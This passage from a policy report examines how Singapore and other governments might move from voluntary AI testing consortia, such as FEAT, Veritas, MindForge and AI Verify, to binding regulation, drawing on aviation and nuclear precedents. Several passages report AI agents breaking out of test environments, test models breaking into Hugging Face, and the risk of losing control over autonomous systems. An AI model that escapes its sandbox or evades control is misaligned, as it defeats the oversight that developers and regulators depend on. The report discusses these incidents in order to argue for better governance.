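Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who proposed enforced self-regulation, also proposed a remedy for capture. In their article *Tripartism*, they argued that regulators and companies cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and officials have discretion, but that these conditions also encourage capture and corruption. Rotating officials or limiting their discretion reduces both the danger and the cooperation.

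Their solution was to give public-interest groups a formal role as a third party. These groups would see the same information as the regulator, join the negotiations, and have the same right to take a company to court. A regulator tempted to be lenient with a company would know that the group could object. Ayres and Braithwaite did not want to eliminate every close relationship between regulators and companies, and concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) similarly argued that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question, to be settled case by case.

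A critical reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objected that the work it answered had underestimated the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Public-interest groups are unelected and have their own funders and causes. In an AI consortium they would also need technical staff, or the companies could outmanoeuvre them in the same technical arguments that officials struggle with.

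Singapore has consulted widely, but consultation gives outsiders no power to block a weak test, and none of the AI Verify Foundation's seven premier members is a consumer or civil-society group. Adding one would be fairly simple for a test of loan decisions, where applicants have an obvious interest and the evidence is mostly financial, but harder for frontier testing. If a test showed how a model could break into a hospital's network, the government would have good reason to restrict the results, and a group that could not see them would have no basis for challenging the regulator's judgement.

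Some evidence suggests that the balance of interests affects the outcome. Stigler's own data showed looser truck limits in states where more farmers owned trucks, so the railways had less success where another organised group opposed them. Birhane and colleagues looked for remedies in campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the lessons include binding rules to manage conflicts of interest in dealings between government and industry. Singapore could adopt such rules without giving up joint drafting.

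### The regulator behind the industry body

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in the American nuclear industry. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with great success in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attributed the contrast with Responsible Care partly to the small number of companies and the weaker competition between them. They also stressed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish operators. The institute had twice passed its own assessment of an operator to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

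By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal document credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. By then King had concluded that successful programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and usually on impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

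Singapore already has forums for industry cooperation, and its accredited testers could supply some of the impartial checks needed. In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) provides the threat of regulatory action. Frontier developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely, and Singapore has no equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up its agreements with them.

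## The case for cooperating first and legislating later

People who want governments to cooperate first and legislate later agree with critics that a voluntary code tends to fail when breaking it carries no penalty, as Responsible Care did in its first years, but they disagree about timing. They think officials and companies can use a voluntary period to learn which tests work, what they cost and which faults matter, and the government can then make the proven parts compulsory. MAS followed roughly this order in finance, from the FEAT principles to its guidelines of October 2026.

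Cooperating first and legislating later can work only if the voluntary period produces something a law could use and companies believe the law is coming. Most of the theory behind this approach concerns the second condition.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, the 1992 book in which they proposed enforced self-regulation, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. The mildest measures, which the regulator uses most, form the base. Suppose a country licensed frontier developers, and one of them released a model without running a required test. The regulator could respond at six levels:

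1. Persuasion: an official points out the omission and discusses how to put it right.
2. Warning letter: the regulator puts the breach on record and spells out what will follow if it continues.
3. Civil penalty: the developer pays a fine.
4. Criminal penalty: prosecutors take the company or its managers to court.
5. Licence suspension: the developer must stop operating until it complies.
6. Licence revocation: the developer loses the right to operate.

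Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to start with persuasion, escalate to tougher measures if the company doesn't respond, and ease off once it does. Persuasion is cheap, and many companies will fix a fault when someone shows it to them. Punishing those companies at the outset makes them resentful, and they start to argue over the letter of the rules.

Other companies comply only when it is cheaper than evading. If the test costs $10 million and the regulator catches one evasion in four, such a company will run the test only if it expects a fine of more than $40 million for skipping it. Persuasion will not work on the company without a credible threat of that fine. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argued that a regulator can be gentler when it holds severe penalties in reserve.

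A severe penalty is not enough by itself. If a regulator's only power were to shut down a developer whose model runs in hospitals and banks, the developer would know the regulator would never use that power over a late report. The middle levels give the regulator threats it could plausibly carry out.

Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid, which covers whole industries, is closer to the argument about AI. At the base, the state lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses that freedom, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary rules with discretionary penalties, and finally to rules with automatic penalties. AI Verify sits at the base. By this logic, it is more likely to change what companies do if they expect the government to move up the pyramid.

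### What Singapore's leaders propose

Singapore's ministers have described a similar sequence for frontier AI, some more precisely than others. Teo expects AI to eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. According to Lee, she argued in September 2026 that aviation would never have grown without the trust of passengers and crew, and that safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing first. She gave no date for the later stage and named no event that would bring it forward.

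Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was more specific at a conference on 12 October. He thought a binding global framework might be realistic only over time, but wanted independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier developers straight away (AsiaOne, *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption*, 2026). He also proposed a global watchdog that could audit AI systems and "progressively tighten requirements" (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). These immediate measures are tougher than a voluntary consortium, but mandatory audits need a government that can impose them, and Wong's government doesn't regulate the companies he had in mind.

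In September Wong had joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
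- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- Members of the United Nations (UN) should "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The Straits Times described this as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the text. The signatories asked companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols, which leaves open who would mandate it. The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

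Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, took the idea to the UN General Assembly on 26 September. He thought the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, so he asked for common rules and, if necessary, new institutions. He suggested exploring a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). He also thought the world might need a body to set common technical standards, and cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models.

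Under a framework convention, states cooperate first by agreeing on principles and institutions, and leave the hard obligations to later protocols. This approach has had mixed results. Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on binding cuts to the chemicals that damage it just two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but binding targets for rich countries took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified them. Ozone was easier partly because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach and the United States wanted a deal. Few companies build frontier models either, but the other two conditions are missing. President Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger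 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

The most developed proposal is the pilot that Wong put to a leaders' meeting on 28 October. Interested countries would agree on incident categories and what each report should contain, then work out how to collect and exchange the reports securely. They would see what worked "before considering a wider framework", AsiaOne reported.

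Wong reasoned that what the world knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares a payment to the wrong person and a clerk stops it. Nobody loses money, and the bank may have no duty to report the error, but another bank using the same model would want to know. Reports of such errors would also give officials a source of information that developers do not control, reducing one of the dependencies that worry critics of consortia.

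The pilot would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway promised talks among experts afterwards but set no timetable and did not announce that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Part of the idea resurfaced in Paris on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a joint declaration. Singapore is not listed as a signatory. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious ones. They agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with exchanging reports. The companies also committed to mechanisms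 for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

### How aviation's rules hardened

Binding law came early in aviation. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when the American airline industry was tiny. Aviation leaders had lobbied for it because they thought the public would not trust flying without federal safety rules. The Act required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft, and investigate accidents and publish their causes. In 1929 the Warsaw Convention made airlines presumptively liable, up to a cap, for the death or injury of passengers on international flights. The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Balakrishnan credited its common standards with enabling 100,000 safe flights a day, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

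The part of aviation oversight that most resembles Wong's pilot programme is the voluntary reporting of near misses, which began half a century after the first federal aviation law. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme, and in 1976 handed it to NASA because pilots were wary of admitting errors to the agency that could suspend their licences.

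The crash is a strong argument for sharing reports of AI incidents across companies and borders. It is a weaker argument for starting with voluntary schemes, because near-miss reporting worked alongside licences, compulsory accident investigation and liability that already existed. Frontier AI has little of this:

- **Licensing.** The United States, where the largest developers are based, does not license anyone to train or release a frontier model. Even a test flight of a new aircraft needs official permission. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, in July 2026 were still under test.
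- **Investigation.** When an airliner crashes, public investigators can demand the evidence. The public learned of that break-in, and of similar incidents at Meta and Anthropic, from the companies themselves.
- **Liability.** Wong has said that existing legal frameworks were not designed for machines that make consequential decisions, and that governments need to rethink responsibility for them, according to VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*.

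Aviation regulators also had better engineering to work with. A modern airliner's wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service, and a manufacturer can test this by bending a wing. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable margin for an AI agent's tendency to break out of its test environment. This supports Teo's claim that technical standards for AI need time. Licensing, investigation and liability need much less time, and aviation had them when its engineering was still crude.

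### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known case of companies policing each other with a regulator behind them. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

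Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained why competent operators put up with this. They believed another serious accident at any plant could close all of them, so each had a reason to care about the worst performer. Rees also showed the limits of peer pressure. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. During the shutdown, the institute sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

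INPO fits the pyramid well, because its persuasion was more effective once the regulator had used a heavy sanction. The law came first here too, as the federal government had licensed reactors since the 1950s. Even with both the institute and the commission in place, inspectors could miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid, damage that neither body had noticed.

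As with nuclear operators, an accident at one frontier developer could bring restrictions on all of them. But developers would find it harder to share lessons. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by explaining a pump failure to a utility in Ohio, whereas a developer that explains how its agent escaped may reveal to rivals how it trains its models. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages candour but means the public has to trust the results.

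### Whether the later stage would come

The main objection to waiting is that binding rules may never follow, or only after a disaster. Companies can cite their voluntary work as a reason not to change the law, and a government that has praised a scheme for years may be reluctant to declare it inadequate. Wong's pilot would not oblige participating countries to go further.

Timing is a problem even if governments mean what they promise. MAS took almost eight years to move from the FEAT principles to its AI guidelines, and the same interval from the September declaration would end in 2034. Lee reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September 2026 that AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even if his estimate is off by several years, agents could reach that capability before 2034. Aviation could learn from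 crashes because each was limited to one or two aircraft. Balakrishnan's list of risks at the UN included a loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI to make biological weapons. After either of these, the world might not be able to apply what it had learned.

Defenders of the sequence reply by citing Teo's warning about badly targeted rules. If Parliament had made AI Verify's three technical tests compulsory in 2023, none of them would have caught an agent breaking out of its test environment.

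This reply is persuasive for detailed tests, which go out of date, but much less so for duties that depend little on the state of the science. A government can require developers to report serious incidents, keep records and admit investigators without knowing how to measure a model's tendency to escape. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most capable models.

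The Air Commerce Act of 1926 suggests how to legislate early without fixing the tests in law. Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to set the requirements for a safe aircraft, and officials revised them as aircraft changed. A legislature could do the same for frontier AI by creating the regulator and its penalties now and letting a consortium's tests become compulsory one by one as they prove reliable. Companies would then negotiate over those tests knowing that the regulator could act if they stalled.

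## What the finance consortium produced: FEAT, Veritas and MindForge

Before making a consortium's tests compulsory, a legislature would need tests that find faults. Supporters of writing tests with industry expect a consortium to produce such tests, while critics expect it to produce tests that every member passes. Singapore's finance programmes provide the longest record of evidence on which side is right, and MAS has published their principles, methods, software and several worked cases.

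### The FEAT principles

MAS drafted the FEAT principles with a committee it convened in 2018. David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, chaired it with Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of the financial firm PrimePartners. Other members came from DBS, OCBC Bank, the insurer Allianz, the stock exchange SGX and the telecoms company SingTel, among others, according to Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics*. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018) reports that MAS also took comments from financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academics. None of these groups represents borrowers or policyholders, although several of the principles concern them.

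The result was 14 principles, which FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reproduces in full:

- Fairness (four principles): AI-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage people or groups unless the firm can justify it. The firm can also justify any use of personal attributes, and it regularly reviews its data, models and decisions for accuracy, unintentional bias and unexpected behaviour.
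- Ethics (two): The firm's use of AI matches its own ethical standards and codes of conduct, and AI-driven decisions meet at least the standards that apply to human ones.
- Accountability (five): Someone with proper authority approves each use of AI, the board knows about it, and the firm answers for models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers can ask about a decision, appeal against it and submit new information.
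- Transparency (three): The firm tells customers that it uses AI and, on request, explains which data affected a decision and what the consequences may be.

Some of these are easy to check, such as whether a bank has a channel for appeals. The first fairness principle is much harder to check because someone has to decide what counts as systematic disadvantage and what would justify it. The ethics principles rely on a firm's own standards, so a firm with a lax code of conduct could easily satisfy one of them.

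### The fairness assessment, part by part

The Veritas consortium started with fairness. In 2020 a core team wrote a method for assessing it. The team's members were HSBC, United Overseas Bank, Element AI, the accounting firm EY, the Australian research non-profit Gradient Institute, and Firemark Labs, which belongs to the insurer IAG. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021), written from inside the team, describes the method. The people who design, build and run an AI system answer 18 questions about it, and an independent assessor, who may work for the same firm, then judges how far the system follows the fairness principles. MAS's slides, *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), describe the product as a self-assessment report on which internal stakeholders comment before the firm reports externally.

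The 18 questions fall into five parts, A to E. Gradient Institute, Firemark Labs and HSBC applied them to a simulated system that picked customers to contact about a personal loan. Their case study shows what a bank does at each step.

In Part A, on system objectives and context, the bank writes down what the system is for, whom it affects, how it could help or harm them, and what the bank means by fairness in this setting. The team decided that if a campaign persuades someone to take out a loan they would not otherwise have had, the marketing system is partly responsible for what follows, including a default. They also noted that lenders had historically approved a smaller share of foreign nationals' applications.

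**Part B, unintended bias in data and models.** The bank looks for ways its records could bias the model. A model trained on past approvals would learn to rate foreign nationals as poor prospects. The bank would then contact fewer of them and have even fewer records of foreign nationals who repaid. The case study considered setting a different threshold for foreign nationals to offset this (Jamieson and Lai, 2021, *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*).

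In **part C, measured disadvantage**, the bank quantifies the harms from part A. One of the team's measures compared the default rate among customers recruited by the campaign with the rate among "walk-in" customers, who had asked for a loan unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. If 3 per cent of walk-in borrowers defaulted, for example, but 9 per cent of the foreign nationals recruited by the campaign did, the bank would have found a harm that counting loans sold would not reveal. McCalman admitted that most such measures treat every harm as equally large. Having a credit card cancelled is a nuisance to a wealthy customer but can be a disaster for someone short of money.

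**Part D** covers the justification for using personal attributes. The team kept nationality as an input because, Jamieson and Lai report, removing it would have led to more rejected applications from foreign nationals in the simulation. Without it, the system would probably have urged them as strongly as citizens to apply, although the lender refused them more often.

A bank could abuse this reasoning to justify using almost any personal attribute, by showing that the attribute makes predictions more accurate. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of practice at selected banks, describes a stricter approach in which a bank compares the model's performance with and without the attribute, then weighs the difference against the harm to the groups at risk.

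For Part E, which covers monitoring, HSBC proposed checking the data for shifts before each campaign, watching the system's choices during it, and having senior managers review the results afterwards.

A large bank may run hundreds of models, and McCalman thought that fully assessing every one could be impossible. Banks can therefore decide which systems are risky enough to examine in detail and which are minor enough to assess less thoroughly or exempt.

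### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model has assessed 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan, 800 from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Approved | 640 | 140 |
| Wrongly refused | 160 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The gap in approval rates is 0.10. Statisticians call this measure equal opportunity because it compares only people who deserved a loan. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred with groups of this size, but roughly one time in three with groups of 80 and 20 applicants. A bank with few minority customers therefore could not learn much from a single round of applications.

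The bank could close the gap in several ways:

- It could approve 20 more creditworthy people from group B, which would raise their rate to 160 out of 200, or 0.80.
- It could approve 80 fewer from group A, which would lower their rate to 560 out of 800, or 0.70. Nobody in group B would be better off.
- It could keep the total at 780 by approving 16 more from group B and 16 fewer from group A. Both rates would then be 0.78.

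All of these produce a gap of zero, so the measure gives the same result for the one that helps 20 people and the one that hurts 80.

The bank can't pick out the 20 reliable people from group B. It can only lower the score that group B needs, which also lets in some people who will default. If it lets in 10 such people, and the bank earns S$800 on each repaid loan and loses S$5,000 on each default, closing the gap costs it S$50,000 minus S$16,000, or S$34,000. It might do better to collect more information, such as records of rent payments, that helps it tell who will repay.

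The table also contains figures that a real bank would not have. The bank never lent to the 220 people it wrongly refused, so it has to estimate how many of the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Suppose it counts all 160 in group A but only 20 of the 60 in group B. It would then calculate group B's approval rate as 140 out of 160, or 0.875, and conclude that the model favours group B. A bank that underestimates how likely a group is to repay when it lends may well repeat that error when it tests for fairness.

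The Veritas method leaves the bank to choose which groups to compare, how to measure the gap between them, the largest gap it will accept and the remedy if the model exceeds that limit.

These choices can decide whether a model passes. One common limit is the four-fifths rule, which American employment regulators adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Group B's approval rate of 70 per cent is 87.5 per cent of group A's 80 per cent, so the model passes. If a bank applied the same 20 per cent tolerance to wrongful refusals, the same model would fail badly, because group B's rate is 1.5 times group A's.

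McCalman defended leaving these choices to the bank. Different measures express different ethical views, and no method could list the right one for every system. The bank therefore has to "stake a claim" about what is fair, preferably while designing the system, and then show an assessor that the system meets it. Outsiders such as ethics panels or regulators can dispute the claim itself if the bank shares it with them. The French financial supervisor similarly concluded that firms must adapt their metrics and thresholds to the context and that nobody can fully standardise them (ACPR, 2026).

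The argument is sound, but it justifies less freedom than Veritas allows. A regulator could require every bank to report three or four standard measures for its lending models and to explain any gap above a default limit. A bank could still argue that a particular gap was fair, but it could no longer choose a measure its model passes after seeing the results. MAS could add this requirement without rewriting the method.

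### Life insurance and the problem of invented data

In the second phase of Veritas, MAS asked the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with the consultancy Accenture, to refine the fairness method and try it on life insurance. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes the test, which used a fictional insurer that wanted to sell policies to its existing customers through a shortened application. An AI model would predict which customers were low-risk enough to qualify.

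The imaginary insurer worried about qualified customers who did not get the offer. It measured the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the model missed, and decided that this rate should not differ by more than 20 per cent between groups, a limit it took from the four-fifths rule. The difference between ethnic groups was within the limit, but the difference between men and women was not. Men were more likely to miss out than women at similar risk. After weighing the loss of accuracy, the insurer set different score thresholds for men and women, which brought the ratio within the limit.

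Here the method revealed a fault and led to a remedy, and the insurer's 20 per cent limit was firm enough to produce a failing grade. The remedy is debatable because a man and a woman with identical scores may now receive different offers, which FEAT permits if the insurer can justify it. The team also found that testing for fairness can conflict with privacy. Data minimisation means collecting as little personal information as possible, but an insurer that doesn't record ethnicity cannot easily compare how it treats different ethnic groups.

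The larger weakness is that Swiss Re and Accenture generated the data. A synthetic dataset can show that the steps work in order and that the calculations detect a difference between men and women, but not that the method would uncover a bias a real insurer had overlooked, because no real insurer had used the model or checked it by other means. Swiss Re had four similar models in use at insurers in South-East Asia at the time, and a published assessment of any of them would have been much more informative.

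The marketing case has the same limitation. McCalman explained that a full assessment reveals a system's objectives, performance and customer profiles, which banks regard as highly sensitive, and privacy law may also protect some of this information. The team therefore published cases that used synthetic and open data, while the banks assessed their own similar systems internally. Those internal assessments would matter most to someone deciding whether to copy Veritas.

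### Ethics, accountability and transparency

In February 2022 the consortium published its methods for the rest of FEAT. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* lists an overall method, a paper on fairness, a joint paper on ethics and accountability, a paper on transparency, and a volume of case studies. For this phase, Li had planned to use customer marketing and insurance fraud detection as the cases for ethics and accountability, and credit scoring and marketing as the cases for transparency.

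Under the ethics and accountability method, a firm checks whether its conduct matches its stated commitments, using measurements where possible. An insurer might record who approved its fraud detector, how many customers challenged a fraud accusation and how often staff overturned one. These checks can reveal bad management. If no customer has ever appealed, the insurer should find out whether customers know they can.

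Under the transparency method, a firm first decides who needs an explanation and how detailed it should be, then produces one. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, and a local one covers a single decision. MAS's 2024 review illustrates the difference with fraud detection. A large payment may be the model's most important warning sign overall, yet the model may have flagged one customer's small payment because it came from an unfamiliar place. A customer who asks why the bank blocked a payment needs the local explanation. Global explanations are more useful to the bank's validators, who check a model before the bank uses it, because a model that relies heavily on an odd input may have learned a pattern that will not last.

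Neither method sets a threshold for failing a system. A bank could fully satisfy the transparency principles by clearly and accurately explaining an unfair decision.

### What the toolkit does

MAS released version 1.0 of the Veritas toolkit, which is free software, in February 2022. It covered only fairness. Version 2.0 followed in June 2023 from a consortium of 31 members, with Accenture and Bank of China as the main contributors, according to iTnews Asia's *MAS led consortium releases toolkit for responsible use of AI*. MAS presented version 2.0 as supporting all four FEAT areas. The code handles fairness and transparency, according to *Veritas Toolkit*, its installation page on PyPI. Ethics and accountability depend mostly on records and procedures, which software that analyses a model's predictions can't inspect.

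To test a credit-scoring model, an analyst loads the predictions, the actual outcomes and the groups to compare, and enters the largest difference the bank will accept. The analyst also states whose treatment matters most, such as eligible applicants, and how serious the impact is. If the analyst doesn't pick a fairness measure, the software highlights one automatically. The analyst can then run a series of functions:

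- `evaluate` calculates all the performance and fairness measures and displays them together.
- `tradeoff` shows how much accuracy the bank would lose at different levels of fairness.
- `feature_importance` removes a protected attribute such as sex and shows how the results change.
- `root_cause` ranks the inputs that contribute most to a bias, which might reveal that postcode is standing in for ethnicity.
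- `mitigate` tries up to three remedies: giving some training records more weight, reducing the link between the protected attribute and the other inputs, and using different thresholds for different groups.
- `explain` produces the global and local explanations.

The last three were added in version 2.0 and make the toolkit considerably more useful for finding out why a model is unfair. A competent data scientist could program most of these calculations without the toolkit, but would have to choose the measures and check the code. The toolkit saves that work and gives the bank's validators a standard file of results to review. It also reports measures the analyst did not choose, so validators who read the whole table can see results that the bank's preferred measure leaves out.

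The software applies whatever limit the user enters. PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit* page for version 1.0 includes a credit-scoring demonstration that compares customers by sex and marital status, uses equal opportunity as its measure and sets the threshold at 0.43. If that number is the largest acceptable gap, a model could approve 90 per cent of reliable men and 50 per cent of reliable women and still pass. The demonstration is meant to teach programmers the commands, and no bank has to copy it, but a busy analyst may well start from it. An official method with a recommended limit would have protected against that.

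Developers from AI Verify, Veritas and Resaro, a tester the AI Verify Foundation has since accredited, later adapted the toolkit to run as an AI Verify plug-in. This gave IMDA's programme the finance consortium's most precise tests.

### From Veritas to MindForge

Veritas assessed models that predict something about a customer, such as whether they will repay. When a bank uses a generative AI chatbot to answer questions about mortgages, there is no list of correct approvals to measure its answers against. An analyst could send the chatbot 500 questions twice, changing only the customer's name, and compare the answers, but someone would then have to decide whether a shorter or less friendly reply to one name amounts to a disadvantage. ACPR concluded in 2026 that firms cannot directly apply bias tests designed for predictive models to generative AI.

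MAS set up Project MindForge in 2023 to study these risks with a group of banks, which released a risk framework for generative AI that November. For the second phase, MAS assembled a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. They wrote the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026. The toolkit covers agents and older predictive models as well as generative AI. Its main document is an operational handbook with sections on oversight, risk management, the life cycle of each system, and staff and infrastructure. These sections match the AI risk guidelines that MAS released for consultation in November 2025. A supplement collects case studies from participating firms, and a shorter handbook for executives sets out 17 considerations.

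A bank that follows the handbook lists every AI system it uses and the purpose for which it approved each one. MAS's 2024 review explains that this list is useful because staff may use a model outside the country or task for which the bank tested it. A model that estimates loan risk for salaried customers in Singapore could do badly with self-employed customers in Indonesia, and a fairness test on the Singapore data would not reveal this.

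The executive handbook is less specific than Veritas about testing, though. As Linklaters summarises it, firms should build in appropriate guardrails and relevant metrics, test thoroughly before deployment and monitor the system afterwards. Two banks could follow this advice in good faith and run tests of very different difficulty. In the same week the Association of Banks in Singapore, the industry's trade body, published a more concrete handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Its members grouped more than 30 of their own uses into seven categories and matched common risks to controls. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a spreadsheet lists each guardrail, the stage at which a bank should apply it and ways to implement it. Supporters expect this sort of detail from firms with direct experience, but listing controls does not test whether they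 work.

The finance consortium's work became broader and less exact as the technology advanced. Its most precise tests cover credit scoring, marketing and insurance, where a firm can count errors and compare groups. For the newest systems, it has mainly described good management. MAS plans to continue the work through a group of MindForge members and other practitioners, whose tasks include developing frameworks for AI agents. If the group produces tests that an agent can fail, supporters will have a much stronger answer to the criticism that consortia avoid strict standards.

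### How MAS could find out whether the methods catch faults

Banks checked their models long before Veritas. Validators at many banks already compare a model's performance across customer groups, which MAS's 2024 review describes as an ordinary reliability test that can also support a fairness assessment. A bank that finds a gap using Veritas might therefore have found it anyway.

There is good reason to think Veritas adds something to banks' existing assessments, which, as McCalman pointed out, concentrate on financial harm. A reliable customer whom the bank refuses never appears in its loan losses. In the worked example, 60 people in group B are wrongly refused loans, and the bank's accounts don't record the error. Asking who was wrongly refused directs validators to a fault that harms the customer more than the bank. MAS could test in several ways whether validators find more such faults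 as a result.

The cleanest test of the Veritas method would be a trial with planted faults. MAS could prepare 40 credit models, bias 20 of them against some group, some more subtly than others, and give all 40 to validators at several banks. Half of the teams would use their usual procedures, and the other half would add the Veritas method. If the Veritas teams found 16 of the 20 biased models and the others found 9, with similar numbers of false alarms, the trial would show that the method helps validators find bias. It would need no confidential customer data, and MAS could repeat it when the consortium revised the method.

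MAS could also ask several teams to assess the same model with Veritas and see whether they reach the same verdict. They might not, because Veritas lets each bank choose the fairness measure and the acceptable limit. Wide disagreement would suggest that a pass depends more on who does the assessment than on how fair the model is.

Evidence from real systems would be more persuasive still. Banks could report to MAS how many models they assessed, how many failed, what they changed and whether their ordinary validation had already found the problem. MAS could publish the totals without naming any bank, which would address the confidentiality concern that led the consortium to use invented data. MAS also has the authority to examine the banks itself. DataGuidance's *Singapore* reports that in June 2022 MAS published a review of whether certain institutions' policies met the fairness principles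 and worked in practice. A count of the faults that Veritas exposed and other checks missed would go further, but neither MAS nor the consortium has published one.

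## What AI Verify produced for generative AI and agents

IMDA wanted tests for the whole economy, and unlike MAS, it had no group of supervised banks to write them with. Its first product, AI Verify, tests the same kind of predictive model that Veritas tests. Since 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have released software for testing chatbots and written two testing guides, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. They have also published 30 case studies in which outside testers examined companies' applications.

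### AI Verify, from checklist to report

IMDA launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. A company that uses it works through a checklist, runs tests on its model and produces a report to show customers or partners. The checklist covers 11 principles in five groups:

- Transparency about the use of AI.
- Explainability and repeatability, meaning that the company can say how the model reached a result and get the same result again.
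- Safety, security and robustness.
- Fairness and data governance.
- Accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment.

For each principle, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists desired outcomes, steps towards them and evidence that the company has taken those steps. One outcome under safety is that the company regularly tests its system for possible harms. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays might record that it repeats its tests after every software update, and keep the dated results as evidence. Those records would show that the hospital ran the tests, but someone who saw only the completed checklist couldn't tell whether the tests were hard enough to find a fault.

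For fairness, robustness and explainability, the company also runs software. The AI Verify Foundation teaches the procedure with an invented credit-risk model that predicts which applicants will default. The user uploads the model together with a set of past cases and their outcomes. The toolkit feeds the cases through the model and analyses the predictions without examining the model's internal workings. The standard report for a model of this type requires three tests:

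- **Fairness.** The software compares the model's errors across groups, much as Veritas does.
- **Robustness.** The software alters the inputs slightly and measures the loss of accuracy. If the model is right about 850 of 1,000 applicants on the original records and 620 on the altered ones, small mistakes on application forms could change many decisions.
- **Explainability.** The software estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose the average applicant has a 20 per cent risk of default and the model gives one applicant 30 per cent. Missed payments might add 8 percentage points and a short job history 5, while a high income takes off 3.

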